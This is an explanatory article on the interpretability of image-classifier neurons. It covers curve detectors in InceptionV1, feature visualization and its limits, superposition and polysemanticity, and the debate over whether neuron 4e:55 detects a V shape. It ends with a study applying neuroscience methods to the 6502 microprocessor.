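Goh and colleagues labelled CLIP's neurons mostly by looking at the pictures that activated them. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an older image classifier, InceptionV1, much more thoroughly, spending months on work they had expected to take a week. In *Curve Detectors* they conclude that each of the ten responds to curves at one orientation. They picked curves because researchers disagreed about whether neurons respond to describable properties of pictures, and because anyone can draw a curve and test a neuron with it.

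### InceptionV1 and its layers

Google researchers built InceptionV1 in 2014 to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the picture and has a grid of activations, one for each patch. The first three layers are conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. The later layers run from mixed3a to mixed5b, and each combines several parallel branches that process patches of different sizes. Researchers usually shorten mixed3b to 3b and write 3b:379 for neuron 379 in that layer. The ten curve neurons are among the 480 neurons of 3b, the fifth layer. Training rewarded only the right class name, with no explicit reward for detecting curves.

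Cammarata and colleagues defend four versions of the claim that these neurons detect curves. They argue that each neuron responds to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to appear alongside them, that it does so across many sizes, colours and textures, and that it has no second, unrelated function. They also argue that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. All four claims are about detection, so they don't establish how much the classifier depends on the neurons.

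### Optimising a picture to activate a neuron

The first test was feature visualization, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert set out the usual version in *Feature Visualization* (2017). If a(x) is the neuron's activation on the picture x, the method searches for

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ],

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the picture becomes less like a photograph, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

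Without the penalty, the search usually ends in a fine, noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. Most possible grids of pixels look like noise, and training does nothing to make the network respond to them sensibly. One choice of R is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which is large for noise. Researchers can also shift, turn and rescale the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. These additions, called regularisation, make the result readable, but part of what a person sees then comes from the regularisation and not from the neuron.

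For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve. Cammarata and colleagues also optimised groups of pictures, rewarding differences within each group, and still got only curves. If a neuron responded about equally to curves and to, say, fur, some of these pictures should have shown fur. The test can't rule out a second function at lower activations, because it finds only pictures that produce extreme activations.

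The pictures also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, an effect the team calls combing, so "curve" is a slightly incomplete label. Combing also appears in networks trained on photographs of places, and nobody has settled why it occurs. The lines may help the network recognize objects such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim, or they may be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors.

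### Photographs at every level of activation

The team then looked at how one neuron, 3b:379, responds to ImageNet photographs. A neuron in this network outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. For 3b:379, the sum averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. Among those cases, the frequency of activations falls exponentially as their strength increases.

Among photographs sampled from the neuron's whole range, those with the strongest activations show curves like the one in the optimised picture. Weaker activations come from curves that are too flat or turned slightly the wrong way. Sums near zero mostly come from straight lines or patches without curves, and the most negative sums come from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the neuron's best orientation.

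Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated pictures. The groups separated cleanly when he compared them with the neuron's activations. This is good evidence against the possibility that the neuron responds strongly to curves but weakly to something else, although Cammarata was the only labeller and is one of the paper's authors.

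Weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones, and most of the pictures that cause weak activations do not contain a clear curve. Cammarata and colleagues argue that an activation should count in proportion to its size. If the value x occurs with probability density p(x), it contributes x·p(x) to the neuron's average output. For example, activations of 10 on 100 photographs add up to 1,000, while activations of 500 on four photographs add up to 2,000. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributes the rest to labelling mistakes and noise.

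To support this, they worked out which parts of a photograph had activated the neuron. Before negative values are set to zero, the activation of 3b:379 is a weighted sum of the activations of neurons in 3a, so each 3a neuron contributes exactly its activation times its weight, as in layer-wise relevance propagation. The team then optimised a picture to activate the 3a neurons in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. Many of the photographs that most activate 3b:379 show clocks, and the optimised pictures suggest that the neuron is responding to the clocks' curves. In many photographs that Cammarata had labelled "unrelated", the method showed faint curves that he had missed.

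This is weaker support than it may seem, because many of the 3a neurons with large weights detect lines and curves. A picture that activates them will probably contain bits of curve whatever was in the photograph, so the 55% figure is safer to rely on.

### Rotated photographs, drawn curves and drawn angles

To test the ten neurons as a family, the team took photographs that activated one of them, rotated the photographs, and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its own orientation, and as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. Ten unrelated neurons that each happened to respond to some curved object would not show this pattern.

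Drawings make the test stricter, because a plain arc contains no clock, wheel or cup that a neuron could be responding to instead. Cammarata and colleagues drew arcs at many orientations and radii and measured the response to each. The most effective arcs activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Tightly bent arcs were effective over a wider range of orientations, as one would expect, since they turn through more directions than gentle ones.

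The neurons also respond slightly to straight edges, so they might detect any shape at the right orientation. To test this, the team drew angles. An angle activated the neuron when one of its sides lay along the line the curve would have followed, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled the neuron's preferred arc. The response grew as the team rounded the corner into an arc. This is consistent with a neuron that detects curves by combining short straight pieces.

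The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or bend barely visible to a person could sometimes move the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" therefore describes the general trend well but doesn't reliably predict the response to a single picture.

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers, and they don't all behave alike:

| Layer | Curve detectors | Response to drawn curves |
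|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Nested small curves, and edges with short lines sticking out | One range of orientations, with a weak second response on the opposite side |
| 3a | Early versions of the neurons in 3b | Similar, with the weak second response |
| 3b | The ten neurons above | One range only |
| 4a | Curves that belong to particular objects | Sometimes several ranges |

Neuron 4a:406 responds to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans viewed at a slant, which explains the extra angles. "Tilted circle" is therefore a better label than "poor curve detector", which drawn curves alone would have suggested.

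### Reading the weights

The tests so far use only the neuron's inputs and outputs. *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced the research programme behind *Curve Detectors*, defends a further kind of evidence, obtained by reading the weights that lead into a neuron and then seeing which later neurons use it.

*Curve Circuits* (2021), by largely the same team, traces the weights back to the pixels. The first layer contains Gabor filters, small detectors of edges at one orientation. Later neurons combine these into detectors of lines, then of lines and early curves, and finally of the curves in 3b. At each step, the detector for a larger shape has positive weights from detectors of smaller pieces that lie along its outline, and negative weights from detectors of pieces that run against it. Because the neurons in each family are roughly rotated copies of one another, explaining one also explains most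 of the others, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

The weights rule out explanations that the pictures leave open. A clock detector would need inputs that carry information about clocks, but the inputs to 3b:379 mostly detect lines and smaller curves.

A similar construction appears in AlexNet, an older classifier. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) studied a neuron there that responds to concentric circles. Its method removes as many weights as it can while preserving the neuron's response to chosen pictures. The neuron's responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while its responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on one shared set. The circle detector therefore seems to combine several curve detectors.

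The curve neurons in 3b feed later neurons for circles, spirals, boundaries and solid shapes. These connections suggest what role the curve neurons play in the computation. But a large weight shows only that one neuron can affect another, and measuring how much it does requires changing the activations.

### Setting the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* then describes how Chris Olah built an artificial version of the circuit from the team's account of its algorithm. He wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers, without copying the trained values. The natural circuit has around 50,000 weights, too many to set by guesswork.

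The hand-made neurons approximate the natural ones on drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. They handle colour and texture less well than the natural neurons, which use additional connections that the simple account omits.

A label such as "curve detector" fits many different mechanisms and is vague enough to be hard to refute. Setting weights by hand requires choosing a sign and size for every connection, and a serious mistake will produce a neuron with the wrong response. Olah didn't fit the weights to the natural neurons' activations, so the agreement between the hand-set and natural neurons is a successful prediction. It doesn't prove that both compute curves in the same way, because different weights can give the same output. Evidence for that has to come from reading the trained weights.

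The comparison uses activations on drawings, so it doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy. A more demanding test would be to ablate the ten natural neurons, record how much accuracy InceptionV1 loses, then substitute the hand-made neurons and measure how much of that accuracy returns. The hand-made neurons would probably restore only part of it, because they have trouble with colour and texture.

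### Scoring neurons against labelled regions

Few neurons will ever be studied for months. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed a much faster approach. It compares neurons' responses with regions that people had marked in 63,305 pictures as showing any of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

For each neuron, the method finds a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. It enlarges the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the picture and marks the region above the threshold. If M is the set of marked pixels in all the pictures and L is the set that people labelled with a concept, the score is their intersection over union,

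IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, the regions labelled "wheel" cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. The neuron counts as a wheel detector even though 60% of its marked pixels lie outside any wheel. An overlap of 160 pixels would also pass, with a score of 160/3,840, or about 0.042.

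The scores are useful for comparing whole layers and networks. Bau and colleagues found that far fewer units matched a concept after they replaced a layer's neurons with random combinations of them, although the combinations carried the same information. This is a reason to take individual neurons seriously. But the method can find only concepts on its list, and "curve" is not among them. In 3b it weakly links many apparent curve and boundary detectors to objects that such an early layer is unlikely to recognise. Researchers have since extended the score to combinations of labels, such as "water or river, but not blue", but this helps only when the list contains the right labels to combine. The threshold is also a problem for a neuron like 3b:379, which is active in 11% of cases, because a cut-off at 0.5% would discard about 95% of those cases.

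### How far to trust optimised pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2021) tested whether optimised pictures help people predict what a neuron will do. Participants saw reference pictures for a unit in InceptionV1, either optimised pictures or photographs from the extremes of its activation range. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%.

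So optimised pictures do inform people, but collecting photographs works better and takes less effort. This hardly affects the case for curve detectors, which rests mostly on other tests. The result also doesn't justify relying on top photographs alone, because participants only had to recognise strong activations, and 3b:379 is rarely strongly active.

Geirhos and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious problem in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, where they built networks in which feature visualization shows whatever the builder wants. A network can detect differences between optimised pictures and photographs, so they added a small circuit that does this. On photographs, the altered unit behaves as before and the network classifies normally. During optimisation, the circuit switches the unit to a different response, and the resulting picture is unrelated to the unit's ordinary behaviour. They also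 found that an ordinary classifier processes optimised pictures of a class quite differently from photographs of the same class through much of the network, so the worry also applies to networks that nobody has tampered with.

This objection weakens part of the argument in *Curve Detectors*. Cammarata and colleagues rely on feature visualization and attribution pictures, both products of optimisation, to argue that the neurons respond to curves themselves. The contributions behind the attribution pictures are exact, but the pictures made from them are open to the same doubt. The objection does not affect the evidence from hand-sorted and rotated photographs, which involve no optimisation. Drawn arcs are artificial too, and a network could in principle treat drawings as a special case, but the responses to them agree with those to photographs. The incoming weights offer the best protection,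 because a hidden switch like the one Geirhos and colleagues built would have to appear among the connections, where someone tracing them might find it.

### Selectivity and importance

A neuron can respond very selectively and still matter little to the model. Morcos and colleagues (2018) examined this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They measured how far each neuron favours one class, with the index

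(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its most activating class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on buses and 1 on everything else scores 8/10, or 0.8. They then ablated neurons and measured the loss in accuracy. Selectivity was a poor predictor of the loss, and neurons with no obvious favourite class were often just as important.

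Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), confirmed that ablating one neuron barely changed overall accuracy, but found that it could considerably reduce accuracy on a few classes. The neuron's selectivity was a good predictor of which classes were affected. Similarly, ablating a later InceptionV1 neuron that responds to right-facing heads and necks causes errors on right-facing animals.

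The size of a neuron's weights may be a better guide to its overall importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) divided neurons into ten bands by absolute weight, ablated one band at a time and retrained the network. Without the top band, two common classifiers fell to about 10% accuracy, which is chance on a ten-class task, and did not recover in 20 rounds of retraining. They recovered from the loss of any other band. The experiment tested whole bands, not individual neurons, and a large weight does not show what a neuron responds to.

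Curve neurons would presumably score low on the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, since clocks, cups and wheels all contain curves. A low score wouldn't mean that the neurons are unimportant, but none of the tests with photographs or drawings shows that they are important. The hand-set weights don't show this either, because they reproduce the neurons' responses and not their effects. The neurons probably have some importance, since they connect to later shape detectors. Ablating all ten and recording the drop in accuracy for each class would measure their importance directly.

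### Curves that no single neuron represents

The ten neurons' combined responses leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of curve orientations. Cammarata and colleagues explain the gaps partly by "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations. This seems to be polysemanticity. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) revisited the gaps using sparse autoencoders, a method of searching for directions across many neurons.

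Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers and tested the resulting units with the same kind of drawn arcs. Some units closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps by responding to curves at orientations where no neuron did. The double curve neuron 3b:359 split mainly into three units: one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third unit was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the unit for both curves weakened and the two single-curve units grew stronger.

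These results support the original account of the ten neurons, since a method that doesn't favour single neurons found much the same detectors. They also correct it, because the full family of curve detectors includes directions that inspecting neurons one by one would not have found. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives chosen examples rather than a systematic count, and the evidence covers only detection.

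The autoencoders at first covered only one branch of 3b, on the assumption that a feature would stay within the branch best suited to it. When Gorton later trained on the whole layer, many features were spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch first studied. An analysis can therefore miss part of a feature if it leaves out some of the neurons. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and gives examples of features spread across layers.

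### From curves to vision transformers

Cammarata and colleagues found curve detectors in every vision model they examined closely. A network that names dog breeds and one that recognises kitchens both need to detect outlines, so someone who discovered 3b:379 in an unfamiliar model could infer little about the model's purpose beyond the fact that it processes pictures.

Recent work on vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process each as a token, connects features to tasks more directly. DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels, is used in many applications. In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 units on it and examined which units different tasks rely on. Marking out the regions of a picture depended on boundary detectors, and estimating depth depended on three kinds of visual cue. Classification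 used units that activate everywhere except on the object being classified. A person who labelled such a unit from the regions it highlights would probably write "background" and miss its connection to the object. As with CLIP, the features alone don't determine what the model is for.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether a circuit in CLIP could work alone. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the model's output was about as poor as with a random circuit of the same size. The researchers then restored the outside features, starting with the most active. The output score reached 0.50 of its normal level with 3% of them restored and 0.98 with 4%. When they replaced the real circuit with a random one, restoring outside features never brought the score back. The circuit was therefore necessary but not sufficient, and an explanation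 that covered only its own units would have left out a small group of outside features that it needs to work.

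## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Curves are easy to describe, which helped researchers settle what the curve neurons detect. Neuron 4e:55, five layers deeper in InceptionV1, became the standard example of a neuron with no single description. *Zoom In*, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published in March 2020, called it polysemantic because it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In October 2026 Cammarata changed his mind, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neuron detects one thing, a V shape. If he is right about this neuron and many others, researchers can study a network neuron by neuron, without first training a second model to untangle it.

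### Three meanings in one neuron

Feature visualization, which optimises a picture to activate a neuron, produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts for neuron 4e:55. *Zoom In* concludes that the neuron responds to each of these, not to "some subtle shared feature" of cats and cars.

Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections and doesn't show which matter.

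The paper also describes a circuit that seemed to explain how neurons like this arise. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, where one would expect another car detector. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, the mixing can't be a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can determine which of them was there.

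### Storing three features in two dimensions

A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and the network has to store three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The layer then holds the sum h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. A later neuron reads feature i by computing the dot product wᵢ · h, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the other two directions it is cos 120°, or −½. The unwanted contribution from the other directions is called interference.

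If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Most neurons in image classifiers pass their sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. After the ReLU, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values.

If the first two features are present, each one's reading drops to 1 − ½ = ½, and the third reading is −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The network therefore recovers the right two features, but at half strength. If all three are present, their directions add up to zero, and the network can't distinguish this input from an empty one. A strong feature can also hide a weaker one. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ½, the second reading is ½ − ½ = 0.

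The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features seldom occur together. Let each feature be present with probability p, independently of the others, and measure the error as the sum of the squared differences between the true values and the readings. A network that stores two features perfectly and drops the third makes an average error of p. The triangle makes an error of ½ when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its average error is

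½ · 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

At p = 0.05, this is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. At p = 0.5, it is 0.56, compared with 0.5 for dropping a feature. The better choice changes when p is about 0.46.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small ReLU networks learn arrangements of this kind in training. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions. The shift was so abrupt that the researchers called it a phase change. The features' directions formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The networks could also carry out at least some kinds of computation on features stored this way.

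These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. But the researchers invented the features, so they knew how many there were and how often each occurred. Nobody knows this about the features in photographs, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. In the triangle example, a neuron lying along the first axis would respond to all three features, so superposition makes neurons polysemantic. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition.

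Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has a dimension for each feature. Rotating the axes separates the features completely, which no rotation could do for the triangle.

Chance can also put two features on one neuron. Training starts from random weights, so two unrelated features may both begin with their strongest connection to the same neuron. If training favours solutions in which few neurons are active, it may strengthen both connections instead of moving one feature elsewhere. This is called incidental polysemanticity, and it can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If 100 features each settle at random on one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. On average, about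 five pairs will share one, even though at least 900 neurons have no feature.

Alternatively, a unit may seem polysemantic because the interpreter lacks the concept that connects its inputs. A unit that tracks entropy would respond to a warming gas and to two gases mixing, and someone who had never studied thermodynamics would probably call it polysemantic. Cammarata makes this kind of argument about 4e:55.

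### The V shape

Zvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a passage from the essay in which Cammarata describes opening a grid of photographs he had seen hundreds of times and asking what single thing they might show. He realized almost at once that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. He now often asks himself how he would describe a neuron without listing nouns, which is useful when the label so far is a list of objects such as "cats and cars".

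He also thinks that 4e:55 is one of more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. He calls these generalized pose neurons. They would help to explain the car circuit, since a neuron that seems to detect dogs facing one way might detect anything facing that way.

Cammarata's main objection to the circuit is that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons. In the triangle example, storing three features in two dimensions is useful only because a later neuron can recover each one. *Zoom In* assumed that something similar happened to the car feature. If it didn't, the circuit shows a car detector contributing to neurons with a broader function, which is ordinary composition. The circuit was also the only one of its kind in the 2020 paper, and Cammarata knows of no other in print.

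But InceptionV1 does recognise cars, so information about them must reach its output somehow. Removing the car neuron's contribution from the dog neurons and measuring the network's accuracy on cars would test his claim directly. If accuracy hardly changed, the old interpretation of the circuit could not be defended. If it fell sharply, the dog neurons would be carrying information about cars, even if no single neuron collects it.

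### A shared shape or a convenient label

Two objects nearly always have something in common, so a person who looks for a shared property will usually find one. Researchers reported in 2013 that the pictures activating a random combination of neurons seemed to share a theme about as often as those activating a single neuron. Bau and colleagues later found a clear difference between the two when they scored neurons against a fixed list of concepts, but the label "V shape" did not come from such a list. Testing it requires checking whether it predicts the neuron's responses to pictures that did not suggest it.

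Several news reports describe further pictures. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell fail to activate the neuron.

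| Picture | Prediction of "V shape" | Prediction of "cats and cars" | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a pool table | Active | Inactive | Active |
| V-shaped flames | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Nose of a bullet train | Active | Probably inactive | Active |
| Fox's face | Active | Possibly active | Active |
| Dobermann's face | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

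The pool table, the flames and the train favour the V shape. The fox looks rather like a cat, and both labels correctly exclude the dobermann and the snail. Reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron also give the V shape some support, because this inhibition makes sense if the neuron detects a point but has no obvious explanation if it detects cats and cars.

This is decent evidence that "cats and cars" is too narrow, but weaker evidence that "V shape" is right, because somebody who already has V shapes in mind can pick pointed objects out of a large collection and skip the ones that leave the neuron inactive. Cammarata's earlier work on the curve neuron 3b:379 suggests a remedy, since he sorted more than 800 pictures without seeing the activations. A researcher could do the same here, sorting pictures by whether they contain a V and, separately, by whether they contain a cat or a car.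 The most informative groups would be pointed things that are neither cats nor cars, and cats and cars with no visible V, such as a flat-faced Persian or a van seen straight on.

Some of the original evidence also fits the new label badly. *Zoom In* reports that cats' legs activate the neuron, and furry legs aren't obviously V-shaped, though a pair of them may meet at an angle. The optimised pictures contained eyes, whiskers and shiny metal, and a neuron that responded only to outlines would have no use for whiskers. (Optimised pictures can mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues showed, so the whiskers alone don't refute the label.)

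Cammarata seems to have adjusted the claim in this direction. According to Head Topics, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. Under the revised claim, a plain V might activate the neuron less than a cat's face does. The V shape would explain why cats and cars share a neuron, but the label would still need to include cats and cars, and anyone predicting the neuron's activations would need to know about all three. The revised claim is more plausible than the original and harder to refute.

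*Zoom In* itself lists seven kinds of evidence for a feature, which its authors meant for other neurons as well as for curve detectors. Optimised pictures and photographs are the first two. Three of the others suit this dispute especially well:

- **Drawings.** Plain Vs of different widths and orientations contain no fur or headlights. If the shape is what counts, the response should fade as the V opens into a straight line or its point becomes round.
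- **Incoming weights.** A V detector should receive positive weights from detectors of slanted edges, arranged so that they meet at a point. A neuron that mixes cats and cars should have one group of inputs for eyes and whiskers and another for windscreens and headlights.
- **Later use.** If later neurons treat 4e:55 as a signal of shape or pose, ablating it should cause errors on pointed objects of many classes and not only on cats and cars.

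Sparse autoencoders are of limited help in telling whether a neuron detects one feature or several unrelated ones. In the previous section, they split a "double curve" neuron into separate units for its two curves. An autoencoder with enough units could probably also split a true V detector into "V in a cat" and "V in a car", because a more detailed description of the photographs can lower its error. That split would not show that the two were unrelated in the classifier.

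Even a label that passes every test may be incomplete. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told reporters that it is easier to understand part of what a neuron does than to guarantee that nothing has been left out. His objection applies to any neuron, but it is especially strong here because people had worked on this network for thousands of hours before anyone noticed the V.

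### How a neuron could acquire related meanings

Cammarata allows that some neurons don't have one simple meaning. He explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find an odd mixture of spelling and meaning. Cammarata traces the idea to a little-noticed part of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

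Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, disagrees with much of the essay but likes this part and gives an example. A neuron may at first detect meadows. When the network later learns about dogs, tennis balls and flowers, the same neuron can start to help detect them, because they often appear in photographs of meadows, where the neuron was already active.

If superposition explains the neuron, it should respond to things that rarely appear in the same picture, since these interfere least, whereas recursive generalization should combine things that look alike, occur together or share some other link. The neuron's final activations may not be enough to tell the two explanations apart, because a chain with enough links can connect almost any two things. Training history is better evidence. If recursive generalization is right, copies of the network saved during training should show the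 neuron acquiring its meanings in order, each linked to an earlier one. Cammarata reports seeing this when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find.

Training the same network from several random starts would be a useful further check. If chance or a lack of space had put cats and cars together, another copy should usually pair cats with something else. If a neuron for both kept reappearing, that would suggest there is a reason for the grouping. In *Signal in the Noise* (ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues found that polysemantic groupings transfer across language models with different architectures and training. They still attribute the groupings to superposition, and they don't find the associations fully intelligible. Their result is evidence against arbitrary packing, but it is compatible with a form of superposition in which related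 features take neighbouring directions.

### Retrained versions of InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 is much messier than the layer with the curve detectors, and researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture, and says weak tools made the layer look even messier than it was. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He now judges 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

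This is probably his best argument about vision models. If the original network mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, a network of the same size trained on the same photographs should have had to mix them too. The result is still compatible with superposition in the original, since a poor architecture might waste neurons and run short. But it shows that a network of this size can do the task without much visible mixing.

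Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons are coarser in smaller networks, where a single neuron covers many kinds of car. In larger ones, it divides into neurons for particular kinds. Superposition predicts more mixtures of unrelated things in the smaller networks, but he says he doesn't find them.

How much we can conclude from these figures depends on what the judges accepted as interpretable. Cammarata would count "V-shaped things, including cats and cars" as one meaning, while a stricter judge would count three. A simple control would be to give judges the same task with random combinations of neurons mixed in, without telling them which were which. If they found those easily interpretable too, we could conclude little about the neurons from the 99% figure.

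Heimersheim accepts the V-shape reading of the cat and car neuron but thinks that some of the essay's experiments couldn't have detected superposition. Several of them retrain a layer with as few as ten neurons, and superposition works well only with large numbers of dimensions. Geometry supports this point, since two random directions in n dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.32 for ten dimensions and 0.03 for 1,000. The triangle does fit into two dimensions, but with only one extra feature and interference of one half. A network with ten neurons may well do better by merging similar concepts, even if a wider one would store thousands of unrelated features.

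Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is due to follow it.

### Superposition outside the neurons

Some of the disagreement comes from using "superposition" to mean two things. A network can represent features in superposition, storing many of them as overlapping directions. It can also compute in superposition, calculating more functions than it has neurons. Evidence that a network stores features this way does not necessarily show that it also computes this way.

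The distinction matters for language models because their residual stream and MLP neurons work differently. Layers read the residual stream through weighted sums, so they can read a feature equally well in any direction. An MLP neuron applies a non-linear function to its own weighted sum, which can make features that share the neuron distort each other. Even if Cammarata is right about the V shape, that is no evidence about superposition in a residual stream, because InceptionV1 doesn't have one.

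Language models appear to store features in overlapping directions. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes how Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models have tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions. All the tokens were represented, their vectors overlapped, and the overlaps shrank in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, as the researchers' theory predicted. This is good evidence that models represent tokens in superposition, and it does not involve MLP neurons.

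The evidence about computation is less clear. One toy model seemed to calculate 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which would be computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that the model relied on an accidental mixing of its inputs, and that its advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) revised a mathematical scheme for compressing many small networks into one after finding that errors in the earlier version grew uncontrollably over several layers.

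Heimersheim still thinks language models more likely than not use superposition, because they seem to perform more independent computations than they have neurons. His main example is looking up facts. Neurons with one meaning each can represent many things in combination. Ten neurons that are each on or off, for example, have 1,024 possible states. But linking each combination to its own arbitrary fact, such as a person's place of birth, takes further computation, and he doesn't see how such neurons could do all of it.

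## Two systems whose function was already known: a processor and a network that adds

The dispute over the cat and car neuron, 4e:55, is hard to settle partly because nobody designed the neuron, so nobody can look up what it does. Two teams avoided this problem by studying systems whose function was already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how a computer chip works, and found that they mostly would not. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that adds numbers and explained its calculation in detail.

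### A chip running three video games

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 team had photographed it under a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, and the connections between them. A simulation built from this wiring diagram reproduces the state of every transistor at every moment and can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were behaviours of a single animal.

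Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The circuit that adds is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method of analysis should lead at least part of the way to this description.

Neuroscientists often study a brain region by looking at what an animal can no longer do after that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same with single transistors, forcing each one on in turn and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

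| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the slip makes no difference to the argument.)

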